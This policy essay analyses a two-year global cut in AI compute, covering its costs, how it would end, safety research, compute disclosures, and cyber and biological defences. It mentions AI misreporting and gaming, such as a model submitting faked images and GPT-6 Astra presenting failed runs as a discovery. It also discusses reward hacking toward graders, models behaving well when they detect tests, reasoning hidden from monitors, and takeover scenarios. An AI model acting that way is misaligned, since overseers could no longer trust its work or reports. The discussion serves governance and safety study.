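In the second row, governments raise the limit by about 60 per cent each month until every chip is running. AI then never advances faster than about three times its ordinary pace, whereas after a sudden release it makes seven months of ordinary progress in the first month. The staged release still loses most of its delay eventually, because companies get to use all the extra chips.

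Stopping the chip factories preserves much more of the delay. In this example, AI eventually recovers about 13 of the 21 months if the factories keep working, but only about two if they stop. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple views of what follows a pause, that AI catches up with its old path or that it resumes at its old rate and stays behind. The true answer is between the two, and here it depends mostly on chip production.

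The first row is a worst case. Companies would be reluctant to buy chips they weren't allowed to use, or to build power supplies for them, so production would probably fall even without a ban. felipecalerof thinks lower demand would shrink the overhang during a restriction lasting several years, but expects hardware to keep improving during a six-month pause. A two-year cut falls between these cases, and companies that expected it to end on schedule might keep building.

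felipecalerof opposes restrictions on chip factories because the collateral damage would be overwhelming. That is a good argument against closing them altogether, since advanced factories also make processors for phones and ordinary computers. Governments could halt only the production of AI chips. Factories would still lose some of their most valuable orders, and manufacturers might need months to restart, which would add to the delay.

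The cut also needs a rule for when it ends. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their much longer halt once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems, experts agree that the methods work, and countries have set up a monitored global project to develop AI. A two-year cut is too short for the first condition to be met, so it needs either a fixed end date or easier conditions.

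Ending a cut on a fixed date is simpler to negotiate, but researchers might not have finished by then. Ending it only once certain tests are passed can make it last too long. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water because waiting a little longer always seems better. A sensible arrangement would release the chips in stages from a fixed date and let inspectors delay a stage only if a specific test failed.

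### What would people lose?

More than a billion people use AI, and a soft pause would interrupt or degrade many of the services they rely on. A company that had used half its chips to serve customers could provide only a fifth of its old service after a 90 per cent cut, and a fiftieth after a 99 per cent cut, even if it stopped all research.

Governments have already interrupted AI services on a small scale. Fortune reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks in 2026 because of export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns. Customers could switch to other models then, but a global cut would affect every provider at once, so prices would rise sharply or companies would have to ration access.

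Some of the lost service would return during the cut. Companies might restore much of their old service within two years by using smaller, cheaper models, even if the cost of running models fell more slowly than its recent rate of five- to tenfold a year. Users would still go without the improvements they would have had if there were no cut.

A 90 per cent cut would cost chip owners about $110 billion in hardware value each year. The United States and China together have roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, according to the estimates used earlier. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, that hardware would cost about $625 billion, and the cut would idle about $560 billion of it. The annual loss assumes that chips last five years.

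This estimate is rough. It probably overstates the cost of the chips, because newer ones provide more computing for the money. But it leaves out the buildings, the power supplies, the revenue from customers, and the losses to chipmakers such as Nvidia and TSMC, whose orders would fall. Cloud companies that borrowed to build data centres would still have to repay their loans, and some might need government help. Bostrom lists recession among the ways a pause could do harm.

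Nobody has a good figure for the wider economic loss. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asked how much growth the world would give up for each year without new frontier models, and reported seeing no great analysis of the question. During a pause in training, businesses could still adapt existing models and reorganise their work around them, but a compute cut would take away much of that benefit too.

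Delayed medical progress could do more harm than any of this. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 100 million in 20 months. If a 20-month delay postponed advances that would have prevented 1 per cent of those deaths, about a million more people would die; at 10 per cent, about 10 million more would. These percentages are illustrative. Bostrom expects AI short of superintelligence to lower death rates slowly, because new treatments need trials and take years to reach most of the world.

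Preparation would reduce many of these costs. The AI Futures Project thinks that unprepared countries might have to shut down most of their AI chips because they could not quickly prove how they were using them. With the right equipment in place, inspectors could let data centres keep serving customers while training stopped. A crude cut is therefore most likely in an emergency that nobody prepared for.

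### Bostrom's case for short delays

Bostrom asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, considering only their own interests. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. Everyone alive will eventually die without radical medical advances, and a successful superintelligence might provide those advances.

His simplest calculation gives people 40 more years of life on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if AI keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it immediately increases life expectancy when:

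(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any x below about 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. A longer average life also does not make a gamble acceptable, because the same arithmetic would favour a plan certain to kill 97 per cent of people if the survivors lived for 1,400 years.

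The comparison also leaves out the option to wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom's next model includes it. Suppose the risk p falls by a constant proportion each year. Waiting another year brings two changes:

- The chance of catastrophe falls, so more people survive the arrival of superintelligence.
- A fraction m of people die before it arrives. They lose a long life only if superintelligence would have gone well, which has a probability of 1 − p.

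Waiting is therefore worthwhile while:

yearly fall in p > m × (1 − p)

This simplified version ignores the small death rate that remains after a success. If p is 50 per cent and m is 1 per cent, the risk must fall by more than half a percentage point a year. Bostrom uses 2.5 per cent for m, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life and raises the threshold to about 1.2 points. The 1 per cent rate is closer to the share of the world's population that dies each year, so it is better for judging a short delay, but over decades the people alive today grow old and die at a higher rate.

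His full formula gives the best time to wait. With p₀ the starting risk, r the rate at which risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ the death rates before and after superintelligence:

best wait = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

For a starting risk of 50 per cent, it gives these results:

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk when superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
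| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best wait is short when safety research goes very well, because the work is soon done, and also when it hardly progresses, because waiting achieves little. Between these extremes, the best wait is usually several years. Waiting decades rarely makes sense because the benefit of waiting shrinks as the risk falls. Cutting a 50 per cent risk by a fifth lowers it by ten percentage points, but cutting a 5 per cent risk by a fifth lowers it by only one, while people keep dying at the same rate or faster.

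By this standard, a compute cut is easy to justify if the risk is high. If the risk is 50 per cent, a 20-month delay needs to reduce it by a total of less than one percentage point at a death rate of 1 per cent a year, or about two points at Bostrom's rate. If the risk is 5 per cent, the same delay has to remove about 1.6 points even at the lower death rate, which is nearly a third of the risk. If the risk is 1 per cent, the delay can't be justified, because more than 1 per cent of people would die while they waited.

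Bostrom's more detailed model also supports a late start. Researchers would make their fastest progress in the weeks and months after they had an AI that matched humans in all areas, because they could study the real system and use it to help them. Progress would stay fast for about another year, then slow. The best pause at that stage often lasts months or a few years, which fits Buterin's one to two years. Bostrom also describes a version in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

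But in Bostrom's scenario, researchers have the chips they need to test the system. Under a 90 or 99 per cent cut they might not, and the fast safety progress that justifies a late pause could disappear. Waiting with such a capable system is also dangerous, since spies could steal it or people could use it to make weapons.

Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom does favour moving quickly towards human-level AI before pausing, although he says his analysis alone does not support any particular policy. Moving quickly is riskier than the pause because it assumes developers will be able to stop at that point, and if they can't, it only brings the danger sooner.

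### Counting future generations

Bostrom's calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out people who have not been born. He says in a preface to the forum version that he had planned to cover them too but set the subject aside because the paper was already long.

Including future lives favours longer delays, because extinction would prevent all of them, whereas ordinary deaths during a delay would not. The main danger of waiting would then be other disasters that could end civilisation for good, such as an engineered pandemic. In the simplified rule, the yearly chance of such a disaster replaces the death rate m.

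Suppose the chance is 0.1 per cent. At a 50 per cent AI risk, waiting is then worthwhile as long as safety work removes more than 0.05 percentage points of risk a year, a tenth of the rate needed when m is 1 per cent. If researchers remove 20 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the best wait rises from about seven years to 21. If they remove 5 per cent, it rises from about nine years to 64. The 0.1 per cent is an assumption, and a higher figure would shorten the best wait. A restriction that made war between great powers more likely would raise that figure.

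People who give much weight to future generations therefore have reason to want far more time than a soft pause can provide. For them, a two-year cut would be valuable mainly if governments used it to set up something longer-lasting.

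## What safety research should the time pay for?

Under Bostrom's rule, waiting is worthwhile only while safety research is reducing the risk. A cut in all compute slows that research too, but how much depends on what the researchers are working on.

Theorists need little more than a laptop. Much of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, also needs little computing power, because researchers can examine a finished model, often a small one, on a few chips. Testing a frontier model for dangerous behaviour takes more, since testers may have to run it many thousands of times. Experiments on how bad behaviour develops can require repeating part of a model's training. Research by AI agents can use the most computing power, because the agents need chips for every hour they work.

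Safety work generally takes less computing power than building new models. For this reason, Anthropic considers the share of chips a company gives to safety a poor measure of its effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures Anthropic published in September.

With a slowdown factor of 6, safety researchers gain from a two-year cut only if they work at more than a sixth of their usual speed, doing more than four ordinary months' work in that time. The speeds below are rough assumptions for a 90 per cent cut with no exemptions.

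| Type of work | Speed during the cut | Ordinary months of work done in two years | Compared with no cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and small-scale interpretability | 100% | 24 | 6 times as much |
| Experiments that slow down 2.5 times | 40% | 10 | 2.4 times as much |
| Research by AI agents | 10%, rising to 27% | 4 | About the same |
| Large tests that nobody can make cheaper | 10% | 2.4 | 0.6 times as much |

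The third row assumes that the computing power needed to run agents falls at the pace estimated earlier for software progress during a cut. Even so, agents would accomplish no more before AI became dangerous than they would have without a cut, and researchers who depend on large tests would accomplish less. A 99 per cent cut would widen the gap between theorists and researchers who depend on large tests. For each step in AI capability, theorists would do 36 times as much work as they would without a cut, while researchers who depend on large tests would do about a third as much.

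Governments could avoid the loss by letting safety researchers keep their chips. They could make this exception if the cut relied on inspectors, but not under Buterin's weekly permit.

### Moving chips instead of switching them off

Larsen and Dean would leave the chips running and limit what companies do with them. Their proposal, from November 2026, has four steps:

1. **Logging.** The company records every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long, and with what model and data. If an AI agent started the job, the record identifies the agent.
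2. **Classification.** People and AI systems decide whether each job counts as capabilities R&D. The company converts the time on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much of its hardware is idle.
3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
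4. **Audit.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

Larsen and Dean want companies to make these disclosures where false statements carry penalties, eventually in their financial reports. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any slowdown short of switching off the chips would need something similar. Whatever the rule, a company could break it by using chips that nobody is monitoring.

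The second column of the next table gives Larsen and Dean's illustration of how an AI company might divide its compute, and the third gives their example of a slower pace. The last two show the same company after a 90 per cent cut. In one, every active use shrinks by the same proportion, while in the other the company protects its safeguards and its other research first. All figures are percentages of the company's original compute.

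| Use | Before | Reallocated | 90% cut, shared equally | 90% cut, safety protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 66 | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 | 2 | 2 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4 | 11 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Other research, including safety | 4 | 11 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Idle or switched off | 7 | 7 | 90 | 90 |

The 66 per cent consists of 64 per cent for capabilities R&D itself and 2 per cent for serving customers whose data helps to train new models.

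If this company stopped all its capabilities R&D and counted its idle chips towards the cut, it would reach only 73 per cent. The other 17 points needed for a 90 per cent cut would have to come from customers, safeguards and safety research. Protecting the safety work would leave customers with about a tenth of their old service. Reallocating chips instead of cutting them would nearly triple the number for safeguards and other research and more than double the number for customers.

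An even larger share of a worldwide cut would fall on work other than capabilities R&D, because the leading AI companies don't own most of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If all five divided their chips as in the example, their capabilities R&D would use less than a third of the world's AI compute.

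Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities R&D at 15 per cent of a company's compute from January 2027 would cause about a year's delay, and a simple calculation supports this. The cap would reduce the share from 66 to 15 per cent, a 4.4-fold cut. If the company's total compute tripled every year, 15 per cent of it would equal the old 66 per cent after about 16 months. Research would be about 16 months behind in compute, but human researchers and existing ideas would make up some of the difference. A percentage cap also allows more compute for research as the company buys more chips, whereas a soft pause limits the total.

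They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and that governments should spend it setting up a lasting regime, such as Plan A or the longer halt called Plan S. On that view, safety research done during the year matters partly because it would help governments decide what the lasting rules should require.

### Telling safety research from capabilities research

The weakest step is classifying research as safety or capabilities work. A better way to make models follow instructions could make them both safer and more useful, and companies would have a strong incentive to call it safety research. Larsen and Dean would classify any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety.

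Counting everything a company does as capabilities work would be simpler still, but it would leave safety teams with no chips of their own, write Westover and Sheffield (2026) in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*. They propose a narrower definition that still errs towards counting too much, because misclassifying safety work does less harm than letting capabilities research escape the cap. They would also ignore jobs that use little computing. If auditors found even this definition too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the exemption for safety work.

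A cautious definition of safety research affects some researchers more than others. Theory needs so few chips that it hardly matters how it is classified. Experiments that train powerful models to see how they go wrong would probably count towards the cap, although they may be the most informative.

The AI Futures Project suggests reserving a minimum share of compute for published safety research. Companies could still use those chips for capabilities research, but they would have less reason to, because they would pay the whole cost and publication would give their competitors the benefit. Auditors could then check mainly whether a company had published its work, without judging what it was for.

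Publication could make the research less relevant to companies' real models, because companies might keep their best methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some details, such as a model's architecture, and would start the minimum at about 5 per cent before raising it to 25. A country could also use such a scheme to show a rival that it was doing its share of safety research. In Gan's model, a promise to do that share makes cooperation last longer.

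Auditing would never be exact. On their proposal's website, Larsen and Dean say their basic method would fail against companies determined to cheat, but stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company that reported using 15 per cent for capabilities R&D might be using 21 per cent, and the cap would cut its research compute only threefold. That is still a large reduction, and far more than any company has accepted so far.

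Governments could instead restrict which models do the research. The AI Futures Project has proposed allowing only models at least nine months old to work on AI R&D. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate compute caps as about equally good or slightly better, and would ideally use both policies. The cap slows research immediately, and the age limit has more effect later. But an age limit would also keep safety researchers from using the newest models unless they were exempt, and an exemption would again require deciding what counts as safety research.

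### Should researchers study real AI systems or wait?

Carlsmith thinks the main purpose of a restriction should be alignment research on real AI systems, with AI doing much of the work. Human alignment researchers are few and slow, and if the problem is hard, they would need far longer than a restriction is likely to last. So the rules would have to provide chips for this research and let safety teams use models capable enough to help. He expects the first few years to be the most valuable, since researchers will make the easiest discoveries first.

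A soft pause would gain time but remove most of the chips that AI researchers would need to use that time, which is a strong argument against an indiscriminate cut.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI take the opposite view. According to a 2024 MIRI post that Carlsmith quotes, they think people are not yet intelligent enough to work on alignment. They would first make some people more intelligent, then leave the problem to those people. Carlsmith adds that Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported interpretability research, so the disagreement may be smaller than it appears from the post.

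There are three reasons to stop all research. If current methods can't work, more research with them achieves nothing. Research on powerful models could also lead to new capabilities. And a complete stop is easier to check, since inspectors don't have to judge what each experiment is for. Carlsmith accepts that a complete stop might be right at first, if further progress is dangerous enough and any exception would be too complicated.

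His main reply is that he expects most forms of human enhancement to take more than a decade, and the enhanced people would probably still have to study real AI systems. If a halt could last 30 years, its supporters might reasonably leave alignment to a later generation, but a two-year cut is too short for that.

The more difficult objection is that AI might do alignment research badly without anyone noticing.

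This could happen, for example, through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a grader scores highly. The model might learn to aim for whatever its grader scores highly, even when its users or developers want something else.

An AI researcher with this habit would try to produce work its assessors liked. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof, so work that satisfies the assessor is usually correct. But in alignment research the assessor may not know the right answer, and a convincing paper with a false conclusion could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

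This danger gives the sceptics a good reason to distrust automated alignment research. But researchers can find out how common the habit is only by experimenting on real models, which a complete stop would prevent. For example, they could teach a model that its grader wants one thing and its users another, and see which it chooses.

### How much of the research can AI do?

AI's share of the work is rising fast. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise, which is one level below full autonomy. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

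To get these figures, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into several hundred categories, according to IT之家. Claude examined how people and AI shared each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated the work was.

AI raters can be far too generous. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, tested whether they could replace people in judging freelance projects done by AI, such as 3D models and animations. The AI raters put the models in roughly the right order, but overrated GPT-5.5's work almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about 2.5-fold, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the model itself. Anthropic's raters had a different task, judging who had done the work rather than how good it was, but the true figure could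 still be well below 26 per cent.

Even if the figure is right, AI that leads a quarter of the work doesn't make research four times as fast. If the 26 per cent measured working time, and AI did that part instantly while people did everything else at their old speed, the speed-up would be:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

The real speed-up is probably larger, because AI also helps people with most of the remaining work. But the parts that are automated last still limit it. By the formula, if AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the other 10 per cent at their usual pace, the speed-up would be tenfold at most.

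People are still better than AI models at some kinds of research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a mistake from an earlier round of the tests. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to write their answers, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. A similar error in a test for deception could make a dangerous model look safe.

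The two best models in that round met 65 per cent of Epoch's requirements on average. Models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble designing workable experiments. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement, and Epoch now uses AI to make basic charts. Epoch's tasks are not alignment research, and a company with more computing power and its own tools might get better results. The weaknesses are still worrying, because alignment research depends heavily on choosing the right question and recognising when an experiment has gone wrong.

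People's capacity to supervise AI agents is another limit. In August, Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked more than 20,000 of over a billion decisions by AI agents, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts for closer examination each week, and people read about 50 of them. Human supervisors therefore depend on other AI systems to select what they examine. If those systems share the agents' faults, people may not notice those faults.

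Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises to let independent evaluators check figures like these from inside the company. Such checks would be especially useful during a slowdown, because a company might ask for more chips on the grounds that its AI researchers were making the technology safer.

For now, the best use of the time is to give AI the experiments that people can define precisely and check afterwards, while people choose the questions and judge the results. AI could also repeat important experiments independently, provided the repeats used different models from the originals. The human part of the work needs few chips and would continue through a cut. The automated part would need protected compute, and at the rate Anthropic reports, that part of the work could be much larger by the time governments imposed a cut.

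### The safety tax

A safer design often needs more compute than a less safe one with the same abilities. Researchers call this loss of efficiency the safety tax. With a tenfold tax, a developer needs ten times as much compute to reach a given level of capability.

The standard example is readable reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before answering, so a person or a monitoring system can check it for signs of bad intentions. A model could instead pass long lists of numbers from one step of its reasoning to the next. This might carry more information for the same amount of computing, but nobody could read it. If the unreadable method became ten times as efficient, developers who kept the readable one would need ten times as much computing to get the same result.

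Other safety measures that make AI systems less efficient include running extra AI systems to monitor agents and limiting how much information agents can pass to each other. The AI Futures Project also recommends not training a model to make its written reasoning look better. A model trained that way could learn to write reasoning that hides its intentions, which would make the reasoning useless for monitoring the model.

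No company wants to be the only one using a safer design that needs more compute. The slowdown formula gives a rough estimate of the disadvantage. If the design needs ten times as much compute for training but no more for experiments, then k = 10 and m = 1. With b = 1, the company's progress would slow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, relative to a competitor that didn't use the design. An agreement would remove this disadvantage if inspectors could confirm that everyone used the safer design.

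Time also makes the tax affordable. If software becomes g times as efficient each year, a developer that waits t years can pay a tax of:

affordable tax = g^t

and still train as capable a model as it could have trained at the start without the tax. At 3.5-fold a year, a wait of 20 months pays for an eightfold tax.

That calculation assumes the developer keeps its chips. After a 90 per cent cut and two years of software progress, the remaining chips would do only about 27 per cent of the work that all the chips did before the cut. The developer would have no computing power to spare for a tax until the cut ended.

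The end of the cut is a good time to start requiring safer designs that need more compute. In the earlier example, the chip factories kept working, so nine times the original compute was available after two years, and software was 2.7 times as efficient. Together, these would multiply training capacity by about 24. A rule that every new model must use a safer design needing 24 times as much compute would absorb all of that increase. Developers would train safer models at about their old pace, and the idle chips would supply the extra compute for safety instead of causing a sudden jump.

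No known design justifies using exactly 24 times as much computing power, and companies would be tempted to switch secretly to the more efficient method. Governments could start by requiring designs that need less extra computing power, and release the chips in stages as inspectors confirmed that companies were following the rule. During the cut, researchers could work out which safer designs are worth the extra computing power, and much of that work could use small models.

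### How would anyone know the work was finished?

Scher and colleagues would wait for years of successful alignment research and agreement among experts. Carlsmith doubts that the problem has an end point of that kind. He would require developers to show, before each new stage of AI development, that the next systems would be safe enough. A method that controls today's models might fail on more capable ones.

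He also warns against demanding something like a mathematical proof of safety before development resumes, because other dangers continue during the wait. He estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on the weight given to future generations. By this reasoning, if research stopped reducing the risk, it would be better to resume development even if the remaining risk were considerable.

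That conclusion is logical but easy to abuse, since a company could argue that its safety team had run out of ideas. Before resuming because safety research has stalled, governments should at least ask whether researchers with other methods or more chips could still make progress.

The AI Futures Project's example of an acceptable risk, about 1 per cent a month for each company, shows how far AI is from normal safety standards. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight. Spread evenly over a month, 1 per cent is about one in 73,000 an hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the disaster could kill everyone. The group accepts such a high figure because the assessors in its example put the risk of a takeover at 75 per cent if companies go at full speed.

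Nobody could confirm by testing alone that a risk is even as low as 1 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 100 attempts, testers need about 300 attempts without a failure. They could easily run that many, but the calculation works only if the tests resemble real use, and a capable model might realise that it was being tested and behave well for that reason. A takeover attempt might also happen only once, in circumstances that no tester had thought of.

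The standard for resuming should therefore include checks that inspectors can make directly. One could be the experiment in which a grader and users want different things. Inspectors would run it on each new model, and development would continue only if the model did what the grader wanted, instead of what users wanted, no more often than the previous model did. Inspectors could also secretly train a model to pursue a harmful aim and see whether the company's safety team discovered it. If the team missed it, nobody should rely on the team's assurance that an ordinary model has no harmful aim.

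Companies should also have plans for surprises. The AI Futures Project gives two examples: a training run that produces a more capable model than anyone expected, and a model that tries to get unmonitored access to a data centre. Inspectors could rehearse both with the staff who would have to respond.

Someone still has to decide whether the whole case is good enough. Within one country, a company could show its evidence to a regulator that kept its secrets from competitors, as drug companies do. Carlsmith argues that this would be much harder between rival countries, because officials don't want to share their AI secrets. So two governments might be able to agree on a cut but not on when to end it.

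He adds that if secret projects were catching up, governments might also have to lower the standard, because keeping the monitored companies waiting would let the secret projects overtake them. How strict a standard governments could enforce would then depend on how many of the hidden chips they had found.

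## Could stronger defences be the durable solution?

Besides safety research, which tries to make AI behave well, Buterin wants defences that would let the world survive AI that behaves badly. In *d/acc* he writes that an AI might take over by hacking computers, creating a "super-plague", or persuading people to trust it or to distrust each other. He would therefore spend the delay on defences against all three, which should work no matter who controls the most powerful AI.

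Vitalik Buterin developed the argument in July 2025, in a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. In one of the scenario's endings, an AI secretly infects most of humanity with a dozen engineered diseases in 2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) republished the reply with objections from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario.

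Buterin's main complaint is that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. Yet in the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. People with technology that good could also protect themselves. Even a partial defence might deter an AI that was already powerful, because it would have a lot to lose if an attack failed.

His argument holds only if local authorities run physical security without depending on the leading AI, the AI cannot hack all their defences at once, and it does not control people's beliefs so completely that nobody prepares.

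### Finding software flaws faster than people fix them

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. VulnCheck, a company that sells data about such flaws, counted 100,222 recorded in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker counted slightly fewer in 2026, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to searches that use AI.

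Attacks have grown more slowly than the number of recorded flaws. Cisco's security researchers found that recorded flaws rose 105 per cent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws used in attacks rose 37 per cent (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, and attackers had already used one of them. VulnCheck, however, finds that attackers still exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, which implies that the number of exploited flaws has doubled along with the total.

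Repairs are far behind. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given security researchers access to its strongest models to search important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, and reports flaws to the maintainers who look after it. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes gave these totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
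| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

VulnCheck's count looks worse. VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). The ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September (VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

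The higher figure, 629, is probably the better measure of repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that this figure counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft find with Anthropic's models and quietly fix in their own products.

Even by the higher figure, the backlog is serious. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws in early September, so maintainers patched about 208 in the next two months. At that rate, they would need more than three years to deal with the other 4,458 reports, even if Anthropic sent no new ones.

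Some of those reports don't need a repair, but somebody still has to read them to find that out. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability and another six were minor. Garrity also found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of one group of flaws as high or critical in severity, whereas the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

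Companies with paid staff can fix flaws much faster than open-source projects. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Techzine reported that businesses used another Anthropic product to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. So AI can already help fix flaws on a large scale, and open-source projects mainly lack people to check its work.

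Installing a fix can take longer than writing it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the usual wait before publishing a serious flaw from 90 days to 30, because other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw. It makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as in critical infrastructure. Buterin suggests getting owners to install fixes by holding them liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe.

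### Would a cut slow the repairs too?

A cut in all compute would slow the AI that finds and repairs flaws as well as the AI that exploits them. Finding flaws more slowly would hardly matter at first. In two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws to its list, while maintainers patched about 208. With a tenth of the computing power, it might have added 1,200, still far more than maintainers patched.

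Losing the AI that checks reports and writes patches would do more harm. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies the shortage of people to confirm findings as the bottleneck. If AI took over more of that checking, defenders would depend on chips at the stage where they are furthest behind.

Attackers might lose less than defenders. They could keep using small models on home computers, which Buterin's cut exempts, and they don't always need to discover a flaw themselves. They can compare a program before and after a repair to see what changed, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the repair. Google's researchers think AI may be making this easier (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). A cut that treated everyone equally could therefore leave defenders worse off for a while.

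If the cut relied on inspectors, governments could avoid this by reserving chips for security work, as they could for safety research. Somebody would have to check that the chips were being used to repair software, because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

With those chips reserved, a cut could help defenders a lot. Cisco's researchers expect the surge in recorded flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. Without a cut, a stronger model might soon find flaws that its predecessor missed, and defenders would have to start again. If AI made only four months' worth of progress in two years, they could fix most of what current models can find before a much better model arrived.

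Buterin expects computer security to favour defenders eventually. Developers would use AI to find every serious bug before releasing a program, so attackers would have nothing left to find. They could also formally verify the most important software, which means proving mathematically that it meets its specification. His evidence includes a long-term fall in bugs per thousand lines of code, but those figures come from a survey by a ChatGPT research tool, which is weak support for such an optimistic forecast.

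Formal verification has also taken a lot of work. In the 2000s, researchers needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, an operating-system core of roughly 9,000 lines. AI could make such proofs much less work, but people still have to specify correctly what a program should do, and Buterin accepts that some specifications will still be wrong. Two years might be enough to verify the small programs that protect secret keys or isolate one part of a computer from another, but it would not be enough to replace the old equipment in every power station and hospital.

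### Clean air, early warning and fast vaccines

Biological defence needs far fewer AI chips than software repairs do. Most of the work is making and installing equipment and training people to use it, which could continue at full speed during a cut. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to speed up research least where it depends on slow experiments, as drug development does. Losing AI would therefore delay this work less than it would delay software repairs.

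Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* gives rough numbers for diseases that spread through the air. Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light might cut transmission fourfold. Tests that tell people they are infected within hours might cut it another threefold, and strengthening the immune system in the nose and lungs might cut it by 1.5:

total reduction = 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

A disease dies out when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. In a population with no immunity, someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 people. Buterin writes that cutting transmission by a factor of 10 to 20 would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. That is true only near the top of his range, since a tenfold cut would leave each measles patient infecting 1.2 to 1.8 others.

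Coverage matters more than the exact multiplier. If the measures protect only a share c of the situations where people infect each other, transmission falls to:

remaining transmission = (1 − c) + c/18

The table applies this to a disease like the original Covid virus, with about three new infections per patient, and to one like measles, with 15.

| Share of transmission covered | Overall reduction | New infections per patient, Covid-like | New infections per patient, measles-like |
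|---|---|---|---|
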